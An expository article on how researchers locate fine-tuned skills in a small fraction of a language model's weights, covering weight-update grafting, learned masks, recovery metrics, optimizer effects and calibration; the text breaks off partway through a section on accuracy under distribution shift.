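# Where Fine-Tuned Skills Sit in a Model's Weights: Sparse Localization of Weight Updates

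## Fine-tuning, weight updates and masks

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns probabilities to what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts an enormous body of text well. In fine-tuning, they continue training on a much smaller set of examples for a narrower purpose, such as telling favourable film reviews from hostile ones or solving school mathematics problems. Fine-tuning usually changes the values of the weights but not the network's structure, so subtracting the pretrained weights from the fine-tuned ones shows how much each weight changed.

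Researchers studying sparse localization look for a small part of that difference that accounts for the new skill, where "skill" means only the measured ability to do the fine-tuning task. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues, 2023) named the problem and reported that about 0.01% of a model's weights could restore more than 95% of the fine-tuned performance. Interpreting such a figure requires a few definitions and keeping some similar-sounding questions separate.

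### How training moves the weights

Pretraining and fine-tuning both use gradient descent. For each batch of examples, the training program computes a loss, a number that is high when the model's outputs are bad. It also computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss would change with each weight, and then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Almost every weight has some influence on the output, so in exact arithmetic almost every weight changes, whether or not the change matters to the result.

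In supervised fine-tuning, each example comes with its correct answer, and the loss is high when the model gives that answer a low probability. For classification tasks, developers often add a small new layer on top of the network and train it together with the rest. This layer has no pretrained weights to subtract when computing the weight update.

Reinforcement learning supplies no answers to copy. The model writes its own, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The scorer can be a second model that has learned human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under that name, the scorer is an ordinary program. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the program returns

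$$v(x,y) = \alpha \ \text{ if the answer is correct, and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed positive number. Training maximizes the average of $v(x,y)$ minus a penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$. The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's output probabilities have drifted from those of a reference copy, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The program may compare a final number with the known solution, or it may be a symbolic verifier or a suite of unit tests, the examples that *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives. The method needs a task that a program can check. *What Broke & Why* (2026) counts mathematics, code and retrieval among such tasks and leaves most open-ended helpfulness to learned reward models.

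### The parts of a transformer

The models in this literature are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to them. The running total is called the residual stream.

A layer has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward layer, also known as the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between tokens. In BERT, an early transformer, each attention head computes a query $W_q x + b_q$, a key $W_k x + b_k$ and a value $W_v x + b_v$ from the incoming vector $x$ (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021, *BitFit*). The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value passes to the first, and an output matrix writes the result back to the residual stream. The feed-forward layer processes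 each token separately. One matrix expands the vector, from 768 numbers to 3,072 in the smaller BERT, a nonlinear function acts on each of the 3,072, and another matrix shrinks the result back. Each of those intermediate numbers belongs to a neuron.

Layer normalization keeps the vectors on a common scale. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a trainable gain and adds a trainable bias. The $b$ terms beside the matrices above are also biases. A bias does not depend on the input.

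Matrices, gains and biases all count as weights, but they differ greatly in number. Ben-Zaken and colleagues found that biases make up 0.09% of the smaller BERT, so a selection of one weight in a thousand could contain every bias in the model. Weights stay the same from one input to the next, unlike activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes as it runs. Each activation depends on the input and on many weights at once, which is why Panigrahi and colleagues looked for skills in the weights.

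### The weight update and the grafted model

Write $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ for the list of pretrained weights and $\theta_{\text{ft}}$ for the fine-tuned ones. The weight update is their difference, entry by entry:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}.$$

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) call $\tau$ the task vector in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Other papers call it the delta. Adding all of $\tau$ to the pretrained weights gives exactly the fine-tuned weights.

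To add only some of it, take a mask $\gamma$, a list of zeros and ones with one entry per weight. The weights where $\gamma$ is one form a region. The grafted model is

$$\theta_{\text{pre}} + \gamma \odot \tau,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Inside the region the model has its fine-tuned values, and everywhere else it keeps its pretrained ones.

A model with four weights is enough to show the arithmetic. Let

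$$\theta_{\text{pre}} = (0.50,\ -0.20,\ 0.10,\ 0.80), \qquad \theta_{\text{ft}} = (0.51,\ 0.10,\ 0.10,\ 0.79).$$

The weight update is $\tau = (0.01,\ 0.30,\ 0.00,\ -0.01)$. With the mask $\gamma = (0, 1, 0, 0)$, the product $\gamma \odot \tau$ is $(0,\ 0.30,\ 0,\ 0)$, and the grafted model is $(0.50,\ 0.10,\ 0.10,\ 0.80)$. The mask selects one weight in four, so its density is 25%.

Density is the share of all weights that a mask selects. Many papers use the term "sparsity" instead, but they define it inconsistently. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) say that a mask that removes 75% of the weights has a sparsity of 25%, while other papers call the same mask 75% sparse. *Localize-and-Stitch* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2024) follows Frankle and Carbin's usage, so its sparsity level of 0.01 is a density of 1%.

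A mask can select individual weights, or it can switch whole matrices or layers on and off together. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mask that can change from token to token while the model processes a sentence.

### Four questions about one update

Papers on fine-tuning often slide between four questions.

The weights that changed are those with nonzero entries in $\tau$, so subtraction is enough to identify them, without reference to the task. In the example, three of the four weights changed, two of them very slightly.

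Which changes suffice for the skill? Here one has to build the grafted model and test it. If $A$ stands for accuracy on the task, a natural scale is the share of the improvement that the region brings back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{A(\theta_{\text{pre}} + \gamma \odot \tau) - A(\theta_{\text{pre}})}{A(\theta_{\text{ft}}) - A(\theta_{\text{pre}})}.$$

A region whose recovery is close to one is called a sufficient region, where the threshold for "close" is a matter of choice. Sufficiency is always relative to the pretrained network, because the weights outside the graft keep their pretrained values and still contribute to the output. A few thousand weights can "contain" sentiment classification only in combination with all the weights that already handle English.

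Which changes are necessary? Now one starts from the fine-tuned model and returns the region to its pretrained values. The cost is

$$\text{necessity} = A(\theta_{\text{ft}}) - A(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \gamma \odot \tau),$$

and a region is necessary if the skill disappears. Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, use both formulas and call the two edits retention and reversion. Reverting a region gives the same model as grafting everything outside it, and Nief and colleagues test necessity in that second way.

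To test whether a region of weights could have learned the skill if trained alone, one goes back to the pretrained model, freezes everything outside the region and trains again. The biases in *BitFit* are a region of this kind. Training searches over all changes $\delta$ for one that makes the loss of $\theta_{\text{pre}} + \gamma \odot \delta$ small, while grafting tries only $\delta = \tau$. So if a region suffices when grafted, good values for it exist, though training may not find them. A region that learns the skill when trained alone may still not suffice when grafted, because it can settle on values that it would never have taken while all the other weights were changing too.

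### Why sufficient does not mean necessary or unique

Consider a model with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that always carry the same value $x$, either $+1$ or $-1$. Its task is to report the sign of $x$, and it answers with the sign of the score $s = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. The pretrained weights are $(0, 0)$, so the score is always zero and the model can only guess. Because the inputs are identical, gradient descent moves both weights by equal amounts. Suppose it stops at $(1, 1)$. The score is then $2x$, so every answer is right.

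Grafting only $w_1$ gives the weights $(1, 0)$ and the score $x$, and every answer is still right. Grafting only $w_2$ works equally well, so each weight is a sufficient region, and the two regions have no weight in common. Reverting $w_1$ in the fine-tuned model gives $(0, 1)$, which also makes no mistakes, so the update to $w_1$ was not necessary. By symmetry, neither was the update to $w_2$. The model goes back to guessing only if both are reverted. A search that returned $w_1$ would have found a sufficient region, but it would be wrong to conclude that the skill is located in $w_1$.

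How much of the fine-tuning gain a graft recovers also depends on the measure. If the model turns its score into a probability with the logistic function, it gives the right answer a probability of about 0.88 after fine-tuning and about 0.73 with one weight grafted. The graft recovers all of the gain in accuracy but only about 67% of the improvement in cross-entropy loss, which penalizes low confidence in the right answer. Liao and colleagues therefore report loss and score margins beside accuracy.

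A small change to the example reverses the result. Let $x$ be 0 or 1, and let the model output "yes" only if its score exceeds 1.5. With weights $(1, 1)$, an input of 1 gives a score of 2 and the right answer. With either weight alone, the score is 1 and the model does not output "yes", so both updates are necessary and neither is sufficient. Yet training $w_1$ alone could have raised it above 1.5 and solved the task, even though its actual update is not enough.

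Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use logic gates to make the same distinction for activations. They show that restoring a component and breaking one are different tests, and neither can replace the other. If either of two components is enough to produce the output (an OR gate), restoring one repairs the output, but breaking one does no harm. If both are needed (an AND gate), breaking one harms the output, but restoring only one doesn't repair it.

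Duplicates are likely in real networks, because fine-tuning trains the attention and feed-forward updates together, and they act one after another on the same residual stream. Liao and colleagues point out that when an experimenter reverts some of these updates, the rest may support the same predictions. A small drop in accuracy therefore does not measure how much the reverted updates could recover by themselves.

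Showing that a region is sufficient or necessary does not show that it is unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls an explanation identifiable when only one candidate meets the agreed criteria, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, treat ruling out the alternatives as a requirement in addition to sufficiency and necessity. Showing both sufficiency and necessity comes closer to showing uniqueness. If reverting the region destroys the skill, the rest of the update is not enough to produce it. This rules out any alternative region with no weights in common, provided that grafting more of the update never hurts. That assumption can fail because updates can work against each other, and even if it holds, alternatives that share some of the weights remain possible. Whether the region helps on other inputs or tasks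 is a separate question from uniqueness, a distinction Yavuz (2026) makes for neurons in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*.

### Grafting, pruning and lottery tickets

An older use of masks over weights is pruning, which makes a network smaller by setting some weights to zero, commonly those with the smallest magnitudes. Frankle and Carbin built on pruning to propose the lottery ticket hypothesis, that a randomly initialized network contains a subnetwork, called a winning ticket, that can match the full network's test accuracy when trained alone from the same initial values for at most the same number of steps. To find a winning ticket, they train the full network, prune its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their initial values, and train those again with the pruned weights held at zero. They usually repeat this cycle several times.

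*Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) divides such procedures into three choices: how to pick the mask, what to do with the weights it keeps, and what to do with the others. Grafting differs from the lottery ticket procedure in all three. The table applies the mask $(0, 1, 0, 0)$ to the four-weight example. A question mark stands for a value that new training would set, and the lottery ticket row treats the pretrained values as the initial ones.

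| Operation | Selected weight | Other weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grafting | Fine-tuned value | Pretrained values | (0.50, 0.10, 0.10, 0.80) |
| Reverting | Pretrained value | Fine-tuned values | (0.51, −0.20, 0.10, 0.79) |
| Training the region alone | Trained again from −0.20 | Pretrained values | (0.50, ?, 0.10, 0.80) |
| Pruning | Fine-tuned value | Zero | (0, 0.10, 0, 0) |
| Lottery ticket | Trained again from −0.20 | Zero | (0, ?, 0, 0) |

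Pruning by size would choose a different mask, because a weight's size reflects all of its training, most of which was pretraining. The largest weight after fine-tuning, 0.79, had barely changed, while the weight that changed most ended at only 0.10.

The treatment of the unselected weights also makes densities hard to compare. A winning ticket with a density of 10% uses only a tenth of the network's weights, whereas a grafted model with a density of 0.01% uses all of them, and its density is the share that differ from the pretrained model. The terms are not always used consistently. Panigrahi and colleagues note that one paper on very sparse "lottery tickets" for language models appears to leave the unselected weights at their pretrained values, which would make its tickets a case of training a region alone.

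## Learning a mask that restores the skill

To find a small region of weights that suffices for a skill, Panigrahi and colleagues trained a mask. They held the pretrained and fine-tuned weights fixed and used gradient descent to choose, for each weight, which of the two values the grafted model should use. The more obvious method, selecting the weights that changed most during fine-tuning, works badly when only a small fraction of the weights is selected.

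### From choosing a subset to gradient descent

Write $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss on the task and $d$ for the number of weights. The ideal mask solves

$$\min_{\gamma \in \{0,1\}^d,\ \|\gamma\|_0 \le s} \ \mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{pre}} + \gamma \odot \tau),$$

where $\|\gamma\|_0$ counts the ones in the mask and $s$ caps the size of the region. Nobody can solve this by trying every mask. RoBERTa-base, the main model in these experiments and a close relative of BERT, has about 85 million weights that fine-tuning was free to change, and the number of ways to pick 8,500 of them has more than 37,000 digits.

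Gradient descent needs quantities that vary continuously, so Panigrahi and colleagues replaced the zeros and ones with values of the sigmoid function, $\sigma(S_i) = 1/(1+e^{-S_i})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as $S_i$ goes from very negative to very positive. They also gave the search a starting mask, $\gamma_{\text{base}}$, and defined the working mask as

$$\gamma = \gamma_{\text{base}} \odot (1 - \sigma(S)) + (1 - \gamma_{\text{base}}) \odot \sigma(S).$$

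The working mask's entry for weight $i$ is $1 - \sigma(S_i)$ if the weight is in the starting mask and $\sigma(S_i)$ otherwise. Either way, $\sigma(S_i)$ measures how far the search has reversed the initial choice to include or exclude the weight. Every $\sigma(S_i)$ starts close to zero, so the working mask is nearly identical to the starting mask at first. Training then adds some weights and removes others.

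The starting mask holds the weights that moved most, measured by $|\tau_i|$. In the main experiments it covered a fraction $10^{-5}$ of the weights, or about 850. The final regions could hold up to ten times as many, so at least nine in ten weights in a full-size region came from the search.

The search itself is short: 100 steps of gradient descent, with 1,024 examples per step and a learning rate of $10^7$. That rate looks absurd beside the $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ that the same experiments used for fine-tuning, but the chain rule makes sense of it. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to weight $i$ in the grafted model, then for a weight outside the starting mask

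$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial S_i} = \sigma(S_i)\,(1-\sigma(S_i))\;\tau_i\, g_i,$$

and for a weight inside it the sign flips. At the start $\sigma(S_i)(1-\sigma(S_i))$ is close to zero, and $\tau_i$ is usually tiny too, so only an enormous learning rate can move $S_i$ at all in 100 steps.

The search favours weights according to the product $\tau_i g_i$, the first-order estimate of how the loss would change if the graft included weight $i$. Picking weights by how far they moved uses only $\tau_i$. With the product, a weight that moved far but barely affects the loss has $g_i$ near zero and is left out, while a weight that moved only a little can be included if the loss is sensitive to it.

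This version does not penalize the size of the region. Panigrahi and colleagues kept the region small by starting from a small mask and stopping early.

### A penalty in place of early stopping

He and colleagues simplified the procedure for *Localize-and-Stitch*. They made $\sigma(S)$ the mask directly and added a price for each weight in it:

$$\min_{S \in \mathbb{R}^d} \ \mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{pre}} + \sigma(S) \odot \tau) + \lambda \|\sigma(S)\|_1.$$

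The $L_1$ norm is the sum of absolute values. Sigmoid values are always positive, so here the norm is the sum of the mask entries, which gives a soft count of the selected weights. The gradient with respect to $S_i$ becomes $\sigma(S_i)(1-\sigma(S_i))(\tau_i g_i + \lambda)$, so an entry grows only when adding more of that weight's update would lower the loss by more than $\lambda$ per unit of mask. After learning the mask, He and colleagues round every entry to zero or one.

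The starting mask sets the initial values of $S_i$. The most-moved weights begin at $S_i = 3$, a mask entry of about 0.95, and all others begin at $S_i = 0$, a mask entry of exactly 0.5. The first model the search evaluates therefore includes half of the update to nearly every weight. The penalty then quickly removes most of these updates. With the reported learning rate of $10^7$ and $\lambda = 10^{-5}$, a single step of plain gradient descent would take $S_i$ from 0 to $-25$ for a weight with no effect on the loss, making its mask entry practically zero.

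He and colleagues aimed for a density of 1%, a hundred times that of the RoBERTa grafts of 2023, and trained the masks for ten passes over 64-shot data (in Panigrahi and colleagues' usage, $k$-shot means $k$ examples per class). They also ran both objectives on the same models. On twelve language tasks with RoBERTa-base, the fine-tuned models average 81.1%, grafts from the penalized objective 80.4%, and grafts from the older one 80.1%. The older objective does better on seven of the twelve tasks but loses by more on the rest. The difference is clearer on eight image-classification tasks with CLIP, a model that links images and text, where grafts from the penalized objective average 89.5% and grafts from the older one 87.1%, compared with 90.5% for the fine-tuned models. He and colleagues suspect that early stopping leaves the older search unfinished. For language, the main benefit of the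 penalty is direct control over density.

### What a few thousand weights recover

Panigrahi and colleagues used prompt-based fine-tuning to train RoBERTa-base on 13 classification tasks. The input is a single text, such as a product review, in seven of the tasks and a pair of texts, such as two possible paraphrases of a question, in the other six. Prompt-based fine-tuning adds a short template with a blank to the input and takes the word the model predicts for the blank as the answer, so the model needs no new classification layer. The researchers kept the embeddings, which map tokens to vectors, at their pretrained values. The training sets had either 64 or 4,096 examples per class, and each score is an average over five random draws of the training set.

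With the larger training sets, grafting fewer than 8,500 weights (0.01%) gave an average accuracy of 91.3% on single-text tasks and 80.9% on pair tasks, compared with 92.0% and 84.3% for the fine-tuned models. These averages cover twelve tasks and leave out TREC, a set of questions that has results only for 64 examples per class. Two of the pair tasks are scored by F1, which balances precision and recall, instead of accuracy. With 64 examples per class, the grafts scored 87.7% on single texts and 70.6% on pairs, compared with 89.1% and 73.3% for the fine-tuned models. Panigrahi and colleagues also found equally sparse regions in models they fine-tuned in the older way, with a new classification layer on top.

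GPT-2 small, which generates text from left to right, needed about five times the density. With grafts of 0.05% of its weights, or up to 42,500 weights, it lost 1.2 points on single texts and 3.4 on pairs. Larger training sets also needed somewhat larger regions. When Panigrahi and colleagues increased the data about tenfold, to up to 50,000 examples per class, they tripled the region to 0.03% of the weights to stay above 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy.

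On harder tasks, the remaining gap closes slowly as the graft grows. QNLI asks whether a passage contains the answer to a question, and the fine-tuned model gets 88.0% of it right. A graft of 0.01% of the weights scores 84.7%, one of 0.1% scores 86.0%, and one of 1% scores 86.5%. Grafting a hundred times as many weights recovers only about half of the missing 3.3 points. It is unclear from these scores whether the last part of the skill depends on very many small changes or the mask search is bad at finding the few that matter.

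Panigrahi and colleagues also measured how often the grafted and fine-tuned models give the same answer. Agreement averages 95.2% on single-text tasks and 88.9% on text-pair tasks. It is also 88.9% on QNLI, well above the roughly 76% expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. QNLI has only two possible answers, so exactly one model is right whenever they disagree. Given the models' accuracies, the graft must get about 7.2% of all examples wrong that the fine-tuned model gets right, and about 3.9% right that the fine-tuned model gets wrong. So the graft makes new errors, but it also corrects nearly a third of the fine-tuned model's errors.

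Searching for a mask is also a kind of training, because it uses labelled examples. In their work on lottery tickets, Zhou and colleagues found that a well-chosen mask can raise an untrained network's accuracy far above chance. Some of a graft's accuracy could therefore come from the choice of weights rather than from what fine-tuning stored in them. One way to measure how much would be to learn a mask over a shuffled copy of the weight update.

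### Masks that do not work

If almost any small region restored the skill, finding one wouldn't show where the skill sits. The basic check is to try random masks, and these don't restore the skill. On QNLI, a random graft scores 50.7%, about chance, at densities of both 0.01% and 1%.

Panigrahi and colleagues and He and colleagues both found that masks selecting the weights that changed most during fine-tuning do better than random masks, but far worse than learned masks at low densities. When He and colleagues have no labelled data, they must select weights by how much they changed, and they use 5% of the weights rather than the 1% they use with a learned mask.

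Choosing weights by sensitivity alone is also unreliable. Panigrahi and colleagues tried the FISH mask, an existing method that selects the weights with the highest Fisher information in the pretrained model for training. Fisher information measures how strongly a small change in a weight alters the output probabilities. At 0.01% density, this mask nearly matches the learned one on SST-2, a set of film reviews, but it reaches only 65.1% on QNLI, and the result varies widely between runs. The Jaccard similarity between FISH masks and learned regions is roughly 8 to 11% at that density. The FISH mask is computed without the weight update, so it cannot take into account which sensitive weights fine-tuning moved.

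The failure of bias-only masks is more surprising, because *BitFit* showed that training only the biases can teach a model many of these tasks. When Panigrahi and colleagues grafted only the biases from a fully fine-tuned model, they recovered little of the skill. So a region that can learn a task alone may not suffice as a graft. When all weights are free to change, fine-tuning evidently makes the useful changes outside the biases.

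Panigrahi and colleagues also tried setting the unselected weights to zero, as in pruning, without retraining. Even masks that kept 90% of the weights failed.

### How much is "95% recovered"?

Panigrahi and colleagues' figure of more than 95% is the grafted model's accuracy divided by the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Any accuracy the pretrained model already had, including from guessing, therefore counts toward the graft's score.

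On QNLI, the grafted model scores 84.7% and the fine-tuned model 88.0%, a ratio of 96%. But guessing gives 50%, so fine-tuning added 38 points and the graft recovers 34.7 of them, about 91% of the gain. For other tasks, a random graft can provide the baseline. Grafting a random 0.01% of the weights changes almost nothing, so the resulting score is a reasonable estimate of the pretrained model's. The table uses that score as the zero point, with all grafts at 0.01% density and 4,096 training examples per class. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

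| Task | Fine-tuned | Random mask | FISH mask | Learned mask | Share of accuracy | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 92.3 | 77.8 | 90.8 | 92.4 | 100% | 101% |
| AG News (news topics) | 92.7 | 65.8 | 80.3 | 91.1 | 98% | 94% |
| QNLI (question and passage) | 88.0 | 50.7 | 65.1 | 84.7 | 96% | 91% |
| QQP (paired questions, F1) | 79.6 | 51.6 | 57.0 | 76.3 | 96% | 88% |

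A random mask on SST-2 "recovers" 84% of the fine-tuned performance when measured by the ratio of accuracies. The learned regions remain impressive on the stricter scale, which measures how much of the accuracy added by fine-tuning they recover. But on the two pair tasks they miss about a tenth of that gain, while the loss appears to be about 4% by the ratio of accuracies.

Some results fall short of the claim even on the lenient scale. With 64 examples per class, RoBERTa grafts reach 93% on TREC, 94% on SNLI (which asks whether one sentence follows from another) and 93% on MRPC (pairs of sentences that may be paraphrases). With 4,096 examples per class, GPT-2 grafts score between 93% and 95% on three of twelve tasks. The misses are small, and the claim holds for all twelve RoBERTa tasks with the larger training sets.

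Panigrahi and colleagues themselves use the stricter measure, the share of the gain, in their experiments on models trained for several tasks at once. *Beyond Learning* (2026), which studies moving modules from one language model to another, also reports the share of the gap between the two models that a transplant closes.

### The optimizer matters

The RoBERTa grafts above come from models trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Developers of language models more often use AdamW, which divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of that weight's gradients, so weights with small gradients move almost as far as weights with large ones.

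Panigrahi and colleagues could not find a sparse graft that performed well when they fine-tuned RoBERTa with AdamW on SST-2 or QNLI, even though SGD and AdamW reach similar accuracy with the embeddings frozen. So the same network can learn a task about equally well and end up with or without a tiny region that is sufficient for the skill, depending on how the optimizer sizes its steps. A sparse graft therefore describes one particular weight update. It does not show that the task needs only a few thousand weights to change, or that every model that learns the task will store it in so few.

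Panigrahi and colleagues do not settle the cause, but looking at a single training step suggests a possible one. For a small step, the loss falls by about the sum, over all weights, of the gradient's size $|g_i|$ times the distance the weight moves. Under SGD that distance is proportional to $|g_i|$, so each weight contributes in proportion to $g_i^2$. Under AdamW the distances are roughly equal, so each weight contributes in proportion to $|g_i|$. If one weight has a gradient of 1 and 10,000 others have gradients of 0.01, the single weight accounts for half of the improvement under SGD, since $10{,}000 \times 0.01^2 = 1$, but only about 1% under AdamW. This is only a sketch, because real fine-tuning takes many steps and the gradients change between them, but it shows how AdamW could spread the same improvement over far more weights.

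Panigrahi and colleagues recovered sparse grafts with AdamW by adding a penalty to fine-tuning itself, $0.001\,\|\theta - \theta_{\text{pre}}\|_1$, which grows with the total distance the weights move from their pretrained values. *Localize-and-Stitch* instead penalizes the mask and leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged. Penalizing movement produces a different fine-tuned model because it encourages the changes to concentrate in fewer weights. The result therefore shows that AdamW can be made to produce a localized skill, but it is little evidence of where the skill sits in a model fine-tuned with ordinary AdamW.

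Panigrahi and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa with AdamW on eight datasets together. They found sparse regions for the individual tasks without any penalty, and adding the penalty brought no further benefit. They speculate that having to do well on many tasks at once encourages a model to keep its skills separate. But the searches also started from different masks, which may explain part of the contrast with the single-task models. The multi-task searches started from an empty mask, while the single-task searches started from the weights that had moved most, which are probably a worse guide under AdamW than under SGD.

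It is hard to say how far the AdamW failure extends, because the single-task evidence comes from two tasks and one small model. He and colleagues add no further evidence for language classification, since they also fine-tuned RoBERTa with SGD. AdamW is the usual choice for large models, so this is the result that most needs repeating at scale.

### Few tests on large generative models

Very few researchers have repeated the experiment on large models that generate text, and the studies from 2025 and 2026 that come closest do not learn a mask weight by weight.

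The largest language model in the two mask-learning papers is GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion weights. He and colleagues took three fine-tuned versions from a public repository and learned masks that select 1% of the weights, using substitute datasets to keep the test questions out of the search. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the graft scored 47.5% against 47.2% for the fine-tuned model. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, it scored 43.6% against 48.8%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the fine-tuned model scored 27.3%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It had hardly any skill to locate, so the graft's 26.4% is weak evidence of recovery even though it is 97% of the fine-tuned score.

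Mahdavinia, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test on a current type of model in *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging*. They used AdamW to fine-tune all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B into separate specialists for mathematics, code, instruction following and other abilities. They chose each mask with a formula instead of a search. Near the end of training the gradient is close to zero, so the first-order estimate $\tau_i g_i$ is of little use. Reverting a weight then raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2} H_{ii} \tau_i^2$, where $H_{ii}$ is the curvature of the loss along weight $i$. AdamW already stores a running average $v_i$ of each weight's squared gradients, which under some assumptions approximates the curvature up to a constant factor. They therefore kept the weights with the highest scores $\tau_i^2 v_i$ and reverted the others to their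 pretrained values.

These masks matched or beat masks of the weights that moved most at every density tested, most clearly between 1% and 10%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys exact instructions about its output, they led by 10 to 16 points at densities of 1 to 5%. On HumanEval, a programming test, a 20% graft scored 83.4%, compared with 78.8% for the fully fine-tuned model. On the MATH benchmark, a 40% graft scored 32.5%, compared with 31.6% for the fully fine-tuned model. Two of the other specialists score zero on HumanEval while the mathematics specialist reaches 70%, so some of the difference in programming scores may come from the form of the answers.

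So AdamW models can lose most of their weight update and keep the skill. But 20% and 40% are 2,000 and 4,000 times the 0.01% density of the RoBERTa grafts. At 40%, even keeping the weights that moved most preserved performance, so the choice of weights matters much less there. The optimizer, model size, task difficulty and lack of a learned mask could each explain the difference in density, and Mahdavinia and colleagues did not try to separate them.

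Other recent work grafts larger pieces. In *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to restore science skills in nine languages to a mathematics version of Qwen2.5-7B, using the general-purpose version as donor. They ran both models on the same inputs, found the output channels whose activations differed most, and moved the matching rows of weights part of the way towards the donor's values. Changing 4.73% of the weights raised accuracy from 12.3% to 16.0%, closing 28% of the gap to the donor's 25.5%. Continued pretraining had moved the two models far apart, which makes this harder than returning part of an update to the model it started from. Still, only 4 to 6% of the top 1% of channels by activation difference were also in the top 1% by weight change, which fits the earlier results.

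*Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) reports copying a span of whole consecutive layers from reasoning-trained models into matching instruction-tuned ones, without further training, in six sets of Ministral, Qwen and Llama models. Among copied spans of equal length, those that overlapped more with the span the study had identified beforehand gave better results on mathematics problems. This is a useful control for location because only the position of the copied layers changes. Nief and colleagues also swap chosen components, to trace how models retrieve facts learned in fine-tuning. Both studies can show that some parts of a network matter more than others for a skill, but neither can test whether a ten-thousandth of the weights would be enough.

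## How grafted models compare with fully fine-tuned and retrained ones

A graft can nearly match the accuracy of the fine-tuned model it comes from and still behave differently. Panigrahi and colleagues found that grafts often have confidence that better matches their accuracy, and that they are often more accurate on data unlike the training examples. The researchers conclude that a sparse region captures the core of the skill and leaves out quirks of the training set. But a graft is also a much smaller update, and shrinking an update without locating the skill can have similar effects.

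### Calibration

A classifier gives each answer a probability, its confidence. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compute by sorting $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

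where $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence is 95%, but it gets only 51 right, or 85%. On the other 40 its confidence is 65% and it gets 26 right, or 65%. The ECE is $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$ percentage points. A low ECE doesn't require skill. A model that guesses between two equally common answers, always with 50% confidence, has an ECE of zero.

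With 4,096 training examples per class, grafting cut the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 7.5 to 2.5 on single-text tasks and from 13.2 to 3.6 on pair tasks. On QNLI, the fully fine-tuned model is right 88.0% of the time and has an ECE of 10.2. If it is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence is about 98%. The graft is right 84.7% of the time and has an ECE of 1.0, so its average confidence is within a point of its accuracy.

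Guo and colleagues explain that such overconfidence can arise because a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower the loss by becoming more confident. Panigrahi and colleagues' fully fine-tuned models reached 100% accuracy on the training examples after 4 to 16 passes through the data, depending on the batch size. The sparse grafts cannot fit the training set perfectly.

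This makes the baseline unusually easy to beat. Panigrahi and colleagues' fully fine-tuned SNLI model has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 10.6, and their graft has an ECE of 1.1. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (2020), Desai and Durrett fine-tuned RoBERTa on the full SNLI dataset and got an ECE of only 1.93. They then reduced it to 0.84 with temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Choosing the constant requires labelled examples held back from training, so Panigrahi and colleagues recommend grafting for tasks with too few examples to spare. But with 64 examples per class, grafting lowers ECE by only about a third, from 11.0 to 7.2 on single texts and from 25.3 to 17.5 on pairs.

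In larger language models, how much fine-tuning harms calibration varies. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points across six models, but also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Fine-tuning can also improve calibration. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026), an 8-billion-weight model that learned to predict users' next "likes" ended with an ECE of 0.56. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) links poor calibration after fine-tuning to what the model already knew, and *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) finds that one more pass through the data can change calibration considerably.

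### Accuracy on shifted data

Panigrahi and colleagues tested models under a large distribution shift, meaning that the test data differed systematically from the training data. They took models trained on QNLI, which pairs questions with passages, and tested them without further training on SNLI and MNLI, which pair statements. They kept only the test examples where one statement follows from the other or contradicts it, leaving two possible answers.

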